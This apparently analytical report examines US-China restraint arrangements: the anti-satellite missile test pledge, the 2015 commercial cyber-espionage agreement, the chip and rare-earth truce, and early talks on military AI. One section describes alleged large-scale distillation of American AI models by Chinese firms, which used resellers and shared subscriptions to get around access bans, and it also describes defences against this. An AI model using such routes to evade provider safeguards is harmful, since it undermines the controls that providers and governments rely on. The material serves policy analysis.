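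Russia and China also objected that the pledge did not cover building, deploying or using the weapons. Since 2008 they have promoted a draft treaty that would ban placing any weapon in space and using or threatening force against objects there. In October 2026 Russia again urged UN members to accept legal obligations not to put weapons in space, RIA Novosti reported. Both governments worry most about missile defense. They fear that American interceptors in orbit could one day weaken their nuclear deterrents, and Trump's Golden Dome plan, announced in 2025, includes such interceptors.

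### The American reply on verification

American officials say that nobody could check whether a country was obeying the draft treaty. First, it is hard to define a weapon in space. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) points out that a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris could use the arm to damage a rival's satellite. An inspector could examine the spacecraft before launch and still not know how its owner meant to use it. American officials also complain that the draft does not cover every threat to satellites. For instance, it would not stop anyone from building or testing the ground-launched missiles that China and Russia already had.

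A destructive missile test poses no such problem, because several governments and private trackers can see both the launch and the breakup. Hill and Desautels both stressed that others could observe a violation, and Desautels added that they could tell who was responsible.

The reply is a convincing criticism of the draft treaty, but it does not explain American policy as a whole. If verification were the only obstacle, Washington could offer to make its own pledge binding, since that rule is easy to verify. Desautels mentioned the possibility in 2022 as a much longer-term effort. By October 2025, US delegates were telling the UN that countries should develop non-binding measures that did not constrain "innovation and freedom to operate in outer space" (United States 2025). Russia and China are also inconsistent, since they demand binding rules but voted against a voluntary version of the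 rule that is easiest to verify. The Lowy Institute article concludes that each side offers a binding rule only where it would give up little it values.

### Where the pledge stands in 2026

The Trump administration has neither withdrawn nor promoted the pledge. In July 2026, an American delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behavior in space, and the pledge was not among them. Congress has not made the pledge law, so any president could drop it without anyone's approval. Two resolutions supporting the UN vote, introduced in December 2022, lapsed within weeks.

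The competition has moved further into orbit. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed for the first time that the United States operates weapons there. In late October, China tested a weapon in low orbit that was part of a system for hitting satellites with a missile or projectile, according to anonymous sources cited in *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Pentagon confirmed a test, while a Chinese embassy spokesperson said they knew nothing of it. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Trump's response: "We test weapons in space." None of this breaks the American pledge, which covers only missiles that climb directly from Earth. A weapon already in orbit could destroy a satellite in a test and produce just as much debris without violating the pledge.

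### Did the pledge change anyone's behavior?

The pledge mostly put existing U.S. practice into words. The Secure World Foundation, which supported it, said that it "solidifies what has been implicit U.S. policy since 2008," in a statement carried by SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Pentagon strongly backed the pledge, whereas the Reagan administration had fought restrictions on anti-satellite tests in the 1980s. American forces can also maintain their skills without such tests. *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Brett, 2026) explains that missile defense interceptors give the United States a latent ability to destroy satellites. Satellites are usually easier targets than the warheads used in interceptor tests, because they follow predictable paths and carry no decoys.

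The pledge explains even less about why China, India and Russia have not destroyed satellites since. China had not destroyed one in the fifteen years before the pledge, and India had stopped after a single test. Russia might have tested again, but it voted against the resolution and has its own satellites and cosmonauts to protect.

The period without such tests since 2022 is also too short to prove much. Countries destroyed four satellites with missiles in roughly the fifteen years before the pledge. At that rate, about one more would be expected between April 2022 and December 2026, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 30 percent even if the pledge had no effect. The earlier gap between the American interception and the Indian test lasted eleven years.

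A pledge can count as restraint even if it blocks nothing a country wants to do today, as long as it might do so later. The US pledge would become a real constraint if a rival carried out a destructive test and American commanders wanted to answer with one, or if the Pentagon developed a new interceptor that it would not trust until it had hit a real satellite. A president could still go ahead, but would have to break a public promise that allies had copied. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, also thought the pledge opened new ways to promote norms in space. Such norms may matter most for countries that have not yet tested. The next country to consider a first test will have to contend with a UN resolution against such tests, which India did not face in 2019.

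So far nobody has had to use this insurance, and the pledge does not show that rivals can restrain each other. The United States did not take the risk of relying on Russia or China, and neither promised anything in return. Making the pledge law would make it harder to abandon. Extending it to every test that creates debris, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests, would demand more of both sides because it would also cover Golden Dome's interceptors and weapons like the one China tested in October. Even that might restrict testing less than it seems. According to two of the anonymous sources, the Chinese test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft, although China has made no pledge and the American one would not have covered such a test.

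## The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial cyber-espionage

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to help its own firms compete. They did so even though a company may not find out for years that hackers have copied its designs, whereas radar can pick up the debris of a destroyed satellite. The rule was a floor on conduct, since both governments remained free to spy for reasons of state and to build up their hacking forces. It was also only a political commitment. Known break-ins by China-based groups became much rarer, but the decline began more than a year before the agreement. By the end of 2018, the US government was accusing China of breaking its promise.

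### What the two governments renounced

American officials treat the theft of state secrets as a normal part of international politics, but they object when a government steals from a company and passes the results to a competitor. In 2015, US officials disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office, and they suspected China. The agreement would not have forbidden that theft, because such records help an intelligence agency rather than a business, but it would have forbidden China to steal an American solar manufacturer's trade secrets for a Chinese rival.

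Under the agreement, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property," including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." The same wording appears in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

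Two phrases narrow the promise. "Knowingly" excuses a government from responsibility for hackers it did not know about. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama recounts and accepts Xi's point that he could not guarantee the behavior of 1.3 billion people. "With the intent" makes the ban depend on the purpose of the theft. The promise allows stealing a jet engine design for a fighter but not for an airliner, even though the same state-owned company might build both.

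Obama also said that the US government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain." If that was true, the agreement did not require the United States to stop anything it was doing. The 1972 naval agreement protected both sides' crews, but the main benefit to China in 2015 was probably that Washington held off on sanctions. Because the United States had no commercial hacking to resume if China cheated, reciprocity could do little to sustain the rule, and compliance depended mostly on fear of punishment.

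### The indictments and the threat of sanctions

The pressure on China began in February 2013, when the security firm Mandiant publicly traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. China denied the charge. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American hacking soon drew attention away from it and made it easier for China to call the United States hypocritical.

On May 19, 2014, the US government charged five Chinese military officers with hacking six American victims in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes these as the first US charges against known state actors for hacking. China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*.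 The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but the indictment showed that American investigators could identify individual hackers.

In April 2015, Obama authorized sanctions on people and companies that profit from serious cyberattacks or theft of trade secrets. By late summer, newspapers reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese people and companies. A week before Xi arrived in Washington, Obama told business leaders he was preparing measures to show that this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset." After the deal, he said the question was whether actions would follow words, and that he could still impose sanctions for past or future hacking.

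### FireEye's count of break-ins

The most detailed public evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant. The report covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye found that these groups had broken into networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016, counting only successful remote entries. Of these break-ins, 182 were at American organizations and 80 were in 25 other countries.

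FireEye also counted how many break-ins were active each month. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016. The decline started in earnest in mid-2014, over a year before Xi's visit in September 2015. The count dipped further just before the visit, which FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid embarrassment.

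The count has weaknesses. FireEye saw mostly its own customers' networks, and its coverage varied by region. Investigators also discover many intrusions long after they begin, so the figures for the last few months were probably too low. The blog emptywheel raised this problem at the time and also criticized FireEye for not showing where the decline had occurred. Late discovery is a less convincing explanation for the 2014 decline, because investigators had had two years to find those intrusions.

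FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company lowered its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because responding to attacks had become quicker and simpler. FireEye was less impartial about the causes, because it gave some of the credit to public exposure of Chinese hacking, which included a report by its own subsidiary, Mandiant.

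Break-ins continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups entered corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. In April and May 2016, three groups got into four firms connected with semiconductor manufacturing, but FireEye did not see them take any data. Because the agreement bans theft but not entry, a hacker who installs a back door and leaves has not clearly broken it.

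Judgments at the time were cautiously positive. In June 2016, Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge. A senior American official quoted by NDTV was not ready to say that China was complying fully.

### Later evidence

CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, was more skeptical from the start. In October 2015, it said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the deal, starting the day after it was made. CrowdStrike had blocked these attempts, so a count of successful break-ins, such as FireEye's, would not have included them. In 2018, it named China as the most active state behind the intrusions it saw in the first half of that year.

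The US Trade Representative, the office that runs American trade policy, began investigating China's technology practices in August 2017. It concluded in March 2018 that China had carried out and supported hacking to obtain American trade secrets, and in November that the practice was continuing. The office was building a case for tariffs, and many of its examples predated the agreement. Its findings are therefore better evidence of a long-standing Chinese policy of commercial hacking than of that policy continuing after September 2015.

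Of two indictments in 2018, only one alleged hacking after the September 2015 agreement. In October, the Justice Department charged ten people, including officers of China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, with a scheme to steal jet engine technology. That hacking had ended by May 2015, before the agreement. In December, prosecutors charged two men with working for the hacking group APT10 in association with the same ministry. Their alleged hacking continued into 2018, and American officials said it violated the 2015 commitment. This was the more serious evidence of a breach, but no court has tested it because neither man has stood trial.

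### What it takes to prove a breach

To prove that China had broken the agreement, an American would have to show who did the hacking, that the Chinese government knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help a company.

Investigators can often tell with some confidence who carried out an intrusion. FireEye looks at the tools a group uses, the hours it works, the language settings in its software and the servers it connects through. A careful hacker can fake any of these clues, so analysts wait until many of them support the same conclusion. Government support is harder to establish. FireEye describes a mixture of soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, some of whom pick the same targets as the state without taking orders from it.

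The purpose of a theft is often the hardest part to prove. Navies and shipping companies both use navigation technology, and FireEye admits that it cannot reliably tell commercial from security espionage without seeing how the thief uses the data. That evidence may emerge years later in a competitor's product, if at all. A government may know more from its own spying but be unwilling to reveal how it knows.

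The agreement did little to help with any of this. It set up a hotline and twice-yearly talks between ministers, and both governments promised to respond promptly to requests for information about malicious hacking. But the ministers' stated job was to review how quickly and how well each side responded, and the text gave nobody the task of deciding whether a government had broken the ban on theft. The talks did survive an early disruption in June 2016, when China sent senior officials to the second round even though the American homeland security secretary had pulled out after a mass shooting in Orlando.

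### Why did the break-ins decline?

The decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it, though the pressure that led to the agreement might have. FireEye's count was above 70 in the month before the May 2014 indictment and began falling soon afterward. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, attributed the decline to several causes, including the threat of sanctions. However, the timing is also consistent with any other change in China that spring.

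One such change was Xi's tightening control over the army and the state. His anti-corruption campaign was under way by early 2013, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new central body for internet security. If some officers had been hacking companies for private gain, Xi had reasons to stop them apart from American pressure. The biggest reorganization of the army's hacking forces came on December 31, 2015, too late to have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Responsibility for the hacking also seems to have moved, since the United States indicted army officers in 2014 but civilian intelligence officers and hackers working with them in 2018.

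Hackers may also have become harder to detect. According to prosecutors, APT10 broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used those connections to reach the clients. One such break-in can expose many victims without a direct attack on each. But FireEye saw no coordinated change in methods. One group replaced its tools after a public report exposed them, while another used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. Better defenses could also have reduced the count, since FireEye included only successful break-ins.

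These explanations predict different patterns. If the agreement mattered, commercial theft should have fallen after September 2015 while spying on governments and armed forces continued as before. If the reorganization was responsible, the drop should be concentrated in army units and cover military and commercial targets alike. If hackers mainly became stealthier, investigators should since have found many break-ins that began in 2015 or 2016 but went unnoticed then. Researchers could test these predictions by recounting the break-ins from those years using what security firms know now and sorting them by type of target and responsible agency, but FireEye's published totals are not enough to do this.

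American pressure and Xi's reforms probably reduced the Chinese army's conspicuous hacking of companies, and the agreement may have kept it low for a while. Civilian intelligence took over at least part of the work, using more careful methods. The reduction would still have helped American companies somewhat, but it was much less than the agreement's promise that neither government would steal for commercial gain.

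### How the understanding eroded

Neither government formally renounced the agreement. In October 2017, officials from the Trump administration and China said they would continue to carry it out. By then, the Trade Representative's investigation had been running for two months, and in July 2018 the United States began imposing tariffs based on its findings.

The 2018 tariffs reduced what China could gain by keeping its promise. In 2015, Beijing could reasonably expect that promising not to hack for commercial gain would hold off sanctions for hacking. But the tariffs were also a penalty for pressuring foreign firms to hand over technology and for buying American companies to acquire it. Even if China had stopped all commercial hacking, it would still have faced most of the same complaints, and a government has little reason to comply with a demand if it will be punished anyway.

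It is hard to say how much the trade conflict affected Chinese behavior. APT10's alleged campaign against service providers began in 2014, long before the tariffs, so the conflict cannot explain all the hacking that later broke the agreement. It probably did more to hurt the chances of repairing the agreement, because each new accusation became part of a larger quarrel over trade.

### Copying AI models through distillation

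By 2026, the dispute over copied technology had moved to artificial intelligence. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another, usually stronger, AI model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies in many countries use the technique, which doesn't require breaking into a computer or copying the other model's code.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) says the six firms had extracted billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They allegedly got around bans on users in China by going through resellers known as "transfer stations" and sharing subscriptions among teams of developers.

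China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as common practice, said that American firms also distill Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against the Chinese companies. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), had not read the reports but attributed China's AI progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

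The 2015 rule does not settle the dispute, because it binds governments and the accused are companies. The American agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is not the same as supporting them. The rule also concerns stolen intellectual property, but the accused firms obtained, often by breaking the terms of use, answers that the American companies sell to customers.

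A less well-known sentence in China's 2015 list comes closer. In it, both countries affirm that states and companies should not use "illegal methods" to exploit technology for commercial gain. But distillation is not illegal in itself, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes. The article also reports that American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.

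The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering and data. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) later reported that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

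American AI companies can therefore defend themselves in a way that the hacking victims of 2014 could not, because every request passes through their own systems. They can look for suspicious patterns and refuse to answer, although resellers make it hard to tell who is sending the requests. The security agencies also advise the companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which would make the copied data less useful.

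Since both governments accept distillation as a legitimate technique, an agreed rule would probably have to target false accounts and disguised access. Companies could detect many violations, but the rule would mostly benefit the United States. The leading Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so American firms rarely need disguised access to study them. Washington would have to offer something in return or threaten a penalty that China could avoid by complying. Such a threat worked for a time in 2015, but the United States has since tightened its chip export controls again, and Beijing may doubt that a promise about distillation would get them lifted.

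## The US-China truce over chips and rare earths, 2025 to 2026

American chip controls were part of a wider economic fight with China in 2025. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China restricts sales of rare earths, 17 metals, several of which are used in the strongest permanent magnets. After both governments tightened their controls that autumn, Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 to suspend the newest ones for a year. They later extended the truce to January 10, 2027. The truce works as a floor on conduct because each country has suspended some of its most disruptive economic measures for now. Both can still build better chips and AI models, and most of the older controls remain.

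### How the two controls work

Frontier AI requires very large numbers of specialized chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese firms. Washington can block sales from other countries too, because its rules cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It imposed the first broad controls in October 2022. The controls are meant to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded them since then "in fits and starts."

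China's hold on rare earths is even firmer. According to International Energy Agency figures in Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026), China mines about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refines about 91 percent and makes about 94 percent of the strong magnets. Electric cars, wind turbines and missiles use these magnets. A new mine in another country does not end the dependence on China if its ore still has to go to China for refining.

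Rare earth controls do damage faster than chip controls. A car factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, while an AI company that cannot buy new chips keeps using the ones it has and falls behind over months or years. For quick effect, Washington has relied more on tariffs and on blocking exports such as chip-design software and jet engine parts.

### The escalation of 2025

Trump announced steep new tariffs on April 2, 2025. Two days later, China announced a matching tariff on American goods and began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. It also barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American entities. Within days, US tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. That month the US also began requiring a license for Nvidia to sell the H20 to China. The H20 was a weaker chip designed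 to comply with earlier rules.

In May, negotiators meeting in Geneva agreed to cut the tariffs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) said China would "eliminate retaliation," but rare earth shipments remained slow, and some carmakers paused production. Washington responded by halting sales of chip-design software and jet engine parts to China. At talks in London in June, China promised to speed up its rare earth export licenses, and the United States lifted the new restrictions within weeks. In July it also let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. Each government had now seen the other give ground after losing access to something essential, which made the tactic more tempting.

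On September 30, BIS published the affiliates rule. The United States keeps a list of foreign companies that cannot receive certain American technology without a license, and some of them had avoided the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which would have added thousands of Chinese firms at once.

On October 9, China announced its broadest rare-earth rules, which added five more metals and required a license for foreign-made products with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare-earth content. A factory in Germany could need Beijing's permission to sell a motor to an American customer. China was copying the American chip rules, which also cover foreign-made products. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called the controls China's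 most stringent yet and noted that they gave Beijing more leverage before Trump and Xi met. Chinese officials blamed recent American measures, including the affiliates rule, although a system this elaborate probably took longer to prepare than the nine days since that rule. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from November 1.

### What the two presidents suspended

The fullest American account of the deal is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The main terms were:

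| | Suspended for a year | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The affiliates rule, the higher "reciprocal" tariffs and measures against Chinese shipping | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and a 10 percent reciprocal tariff |
| China | The October rare-earth rules, the higher retaliatory tariffs and measures against American companies | Licenses for the seven rare earths restricted in April, and a 10 percent tariff |

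The United States also cut its tariff over fentanyl by 10 percentage points. China promised to restrict exports of the chemicals used to make the drug and to buy at least 25 million metric tons of American soybeans a year through 2028.

The White House list of American actions does not mention chips. Washington gave up a rule that would have made its controls harder to evade, but it kept the controls. It may also have made a broader promise. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, technology analyst Paul Triolo describes a pledge in Busan that neither side would take steps the other viewed as major escalations. The White House list contains nothing so general. Such a pledge would be hard to apply because each government could decide for itself what counted as a major escalation.

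China kept the rare earth export controls it imposed in April 2025. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that Chinese exporters still need case-by-case licenses for all seven metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which high-performance magnets require. The White House was too optimistic when it said China would issue general licenses to American customers and their suppliers, amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023."

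### The H200 and China's reluctance to buy it

In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. BIS wrote the change into its licensing policy in January. The conditions, printed in the Federal Register, cap total shipments of a chip to China at half of what the manufacturer ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely.

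Few sales followed. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Beijing had delayed purchases because officials disagreed about whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on the United States. China's leading AI companies wanted the computing power, she writes, while security officials would accept American chips only temporarily. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described "a paucity of orders," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips, where he thought China was "probably many years behind."

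The low sales are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese companies would like to buy. They suggest that Beijing does not expect the truce to last, since a government confident of future supplies would have less reason to turn down the best chips on offer. American supporters of the sales hoped to keep China reliant on American technology, and opponents feared speeding up Chinese AI, but neither can happen on a large scale until the chips arrive.

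### New boards and new restrictions

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Harding (2026) notes in the Heritage Foundation report *Predictability Without Breakthrough* that the White House confined the trade board to "non-sensitive goods." The trade board's main task was to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side. Junmin Wang, a sociologist in the DigiChina forum, saw the boards as a way to avoid "surprise attacks" on the truce. But the worst surprises of 2025 involved chips and rare earths, which are highly sensitive goods, so the trade board may not cover them.

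China also promised in May to address American concerns about rare-earth shortages, which the Busan deal should already have resolved. Harding lists GE Aerospace and Coherent, a maker of lasers and optical components, among the companies that had been unable to get the metals. Triolo had expected the presidents to reaffirm the Busan pledge, but they apparently did not.

Both governments soon added restrictions that the published terms did not forbid. On May 31, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips going to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On June 8, Washington expanded its list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. China responded on June 22 by restricting exports to ten American entities, according to *China Hits Back*, an analysis by the metals market firm SMM. Two of them, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to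 the American effort to end dependence on China. SMM considered the restrictions largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports but expected them to delay American rare-earth projects and raise their costs. Neither government revived the rules it had suspended in Busan.

In September, just before Xi visited Washington, Bessent announced that the truce would be extended by two months while the two sides explored a larger deal. He said China was keeping its soybean promise but falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The formal extensions came on November 9, a day before most of the suspensions were to end. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the affiliates rule to January 10, and AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists Chinese suspensions running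 to the same date.

China banned dual-use exports to 16 American entities in April 2025. It has suspended the ban during the truce, but Chinese companies must still apply for a license to supply any of these entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

### The remote-access rule

A week later, on November 16, the United States issued its most important new chip restriction since the deal. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in data centers abroad. The new rule requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals about 760 H200s, by Nvidia's published specifications. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia,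 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington suspects of letting chips through to China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they file monthly reports.

The timing was provocative, since Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule and met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. The immediate cause was domestic. Officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Bessent had publicly said the Commerce Department was late to act. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent was also leading the trade talks with China, so the administration presumably thought the truce would survive the rule.

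China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule did not breach the published terms, because Washington had never promised to leave its chip controls alone, but it may well have breached the pledge Triolo describes. But on November 24, China extended another of its suspensions, which covers part of its controls on dual-use exports to the United States, until January 27. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) announced this in one sentence without mentioning chips.

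### Why the truce held

The most convincing explanation is that each side fears the other's response. In 2025, both governments learned how quickly a cutoff could hurt their own companies, and either could easily impose another. The suspended rules are already written, so either side could bring its own back by letting the suspension expire. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking lacked this symmetry because the United States had no commercial hacking to resume. Triolo argues that "escalate to de-escalate" had become a dead end, causing collateral damage without creating stable leverage.

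Breaches of the main terms would also be public. An export control works only if companies know about it, so a government has to publish it, and the other side can read it the same day. Each country could see without inspectors that the affiliates rule and the October rare-earth rules were still suspended.

The truce has done better at preventing new rules than at guaranteeing supplies, because licensing is much less transparent. When an American manufacturer waits months for a shipment of dysprosium, it cannot easily tell whether Beijing is applying pressure or the licensing office is short of staff. China can therefore reduce supplies without openly breaking the truce, and complaints in the spring of 2026 suggest that it may have done so. Washington has similar discretion over how quickly it approves chip licenses and how hard it pursues smugglers.

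The summit schedule may also have helped sustain the truce. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December, and neither would have wanted to ruin the next summit. If this explanation is right, the truce is more fragile than it looks, because the two sides' restraint depends on always having another meeting planned.

### Who gained from the time?

Critics of the truce say that Washington neglected its own security to preserve it. *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (CNAS, 2026), published in January by an American think tank, found that the administration had "effectively paused any new competitive actions toward China." For fear of upsetting the truce, it had imposed no new export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyber-espionage. The Commerce Department had also withdrawn a plan to restrict Chinese drones. Trump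 later lent the criticism some support by suggesting that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions in the Megaspeed case to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

The freeze was real in early 2026 but did not last. The May guidance, the June list and the November rule all tightened American policy while the truce was in effect. The United States gave up the affiliates rule for longer, which matters because Chinese companies on the American list can keep buying through subsidiaries in the meantime.

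China was also using the time to build its own chips. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind, an extra year will not close the gap, but he was the official defending the truce and had reason to play down the danger. The American controls on chipmaking tools stayed in force and are meant to keep China behind.

Defenders reply that the United States needed time at least as much. Since April 2025, Western governments have committed billions of dollars to mines, refineries and magnet factories. But even if every project planned outside China goes ahead, they will together meet much less than 20 percent of world demand for rare-earth magnets in 2035, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in Global Rift. The United States would need most of a decade to free its whole economy from Chinese supplies. It could probably protect its weapons production sooner, because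 the armed forces use only a small share of the magnets.

Without the truce, China's October rules would have hit American companies before they had other suppliers, and US chip controls would have done nothing to replace the lost magnets. Accepting the truce was therefore sensible, provided that Washington uses the time to build new supplies. China's restrictions on MP Materials and USA Rare Earth show that Beijing intends to make that difficult.

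### Prospects after January 10

By early December, Trump and Xi had not agreed on what would follow the truce. Reuters expected them to decide when they met at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also had to settle the proposed tariff cuts left unfinished in Shenzhen.

Tariffs could threaten the truce even if both sides want to continue it. American courts have struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency law, and his administration intends to replace them using Section 301, the trade law behind the 2018 tariffs on China. Beijing said in November that it would adjust its own tariffs in response to what Washington did. The chip dispute is also unresolved. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license under the new rule, so the full effect on China could come only after the truce expires.

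Another short extension looks more likely than a collapse. Both governments renewed their suspensions in November, and China extended another even after the chip rule. But two-month renewals give companies little basis for planning, and the January deadline will be the first with no summit scheduled soon after it.

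## US-China understandings on military AI and AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

The officials who ran the trade truce also took charge of talks on AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on AI risks and promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become, and much of it is unfinished. Neither government defined an AI incident when it announced the channel, and the evidence for the agreement on military decisions is mainly Bessent's description.

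### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the risks of military AI, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the later talks. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts of the talks, the American side complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on AI technology.

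In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their accounts of the meeting. It was new mainly for China, because the United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment at a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had said they would keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima commitment covers only the decision itself.

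The difference matters because AI can influence a decision without making it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the nonbinding Lima consensus encouraging but argues that it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI used to process warnings and reports may give a leader false confidence about what is happening. A president could then make the decision personally, as promised, but base it on an AI system's mistake.

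### The talks resume in 2026

The two governments did not hold official AI talks again for more than two years. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart them, but the two sides described the agreement differently. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that the presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. Bessent said that talks on "AI protocols" would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started about four months later.

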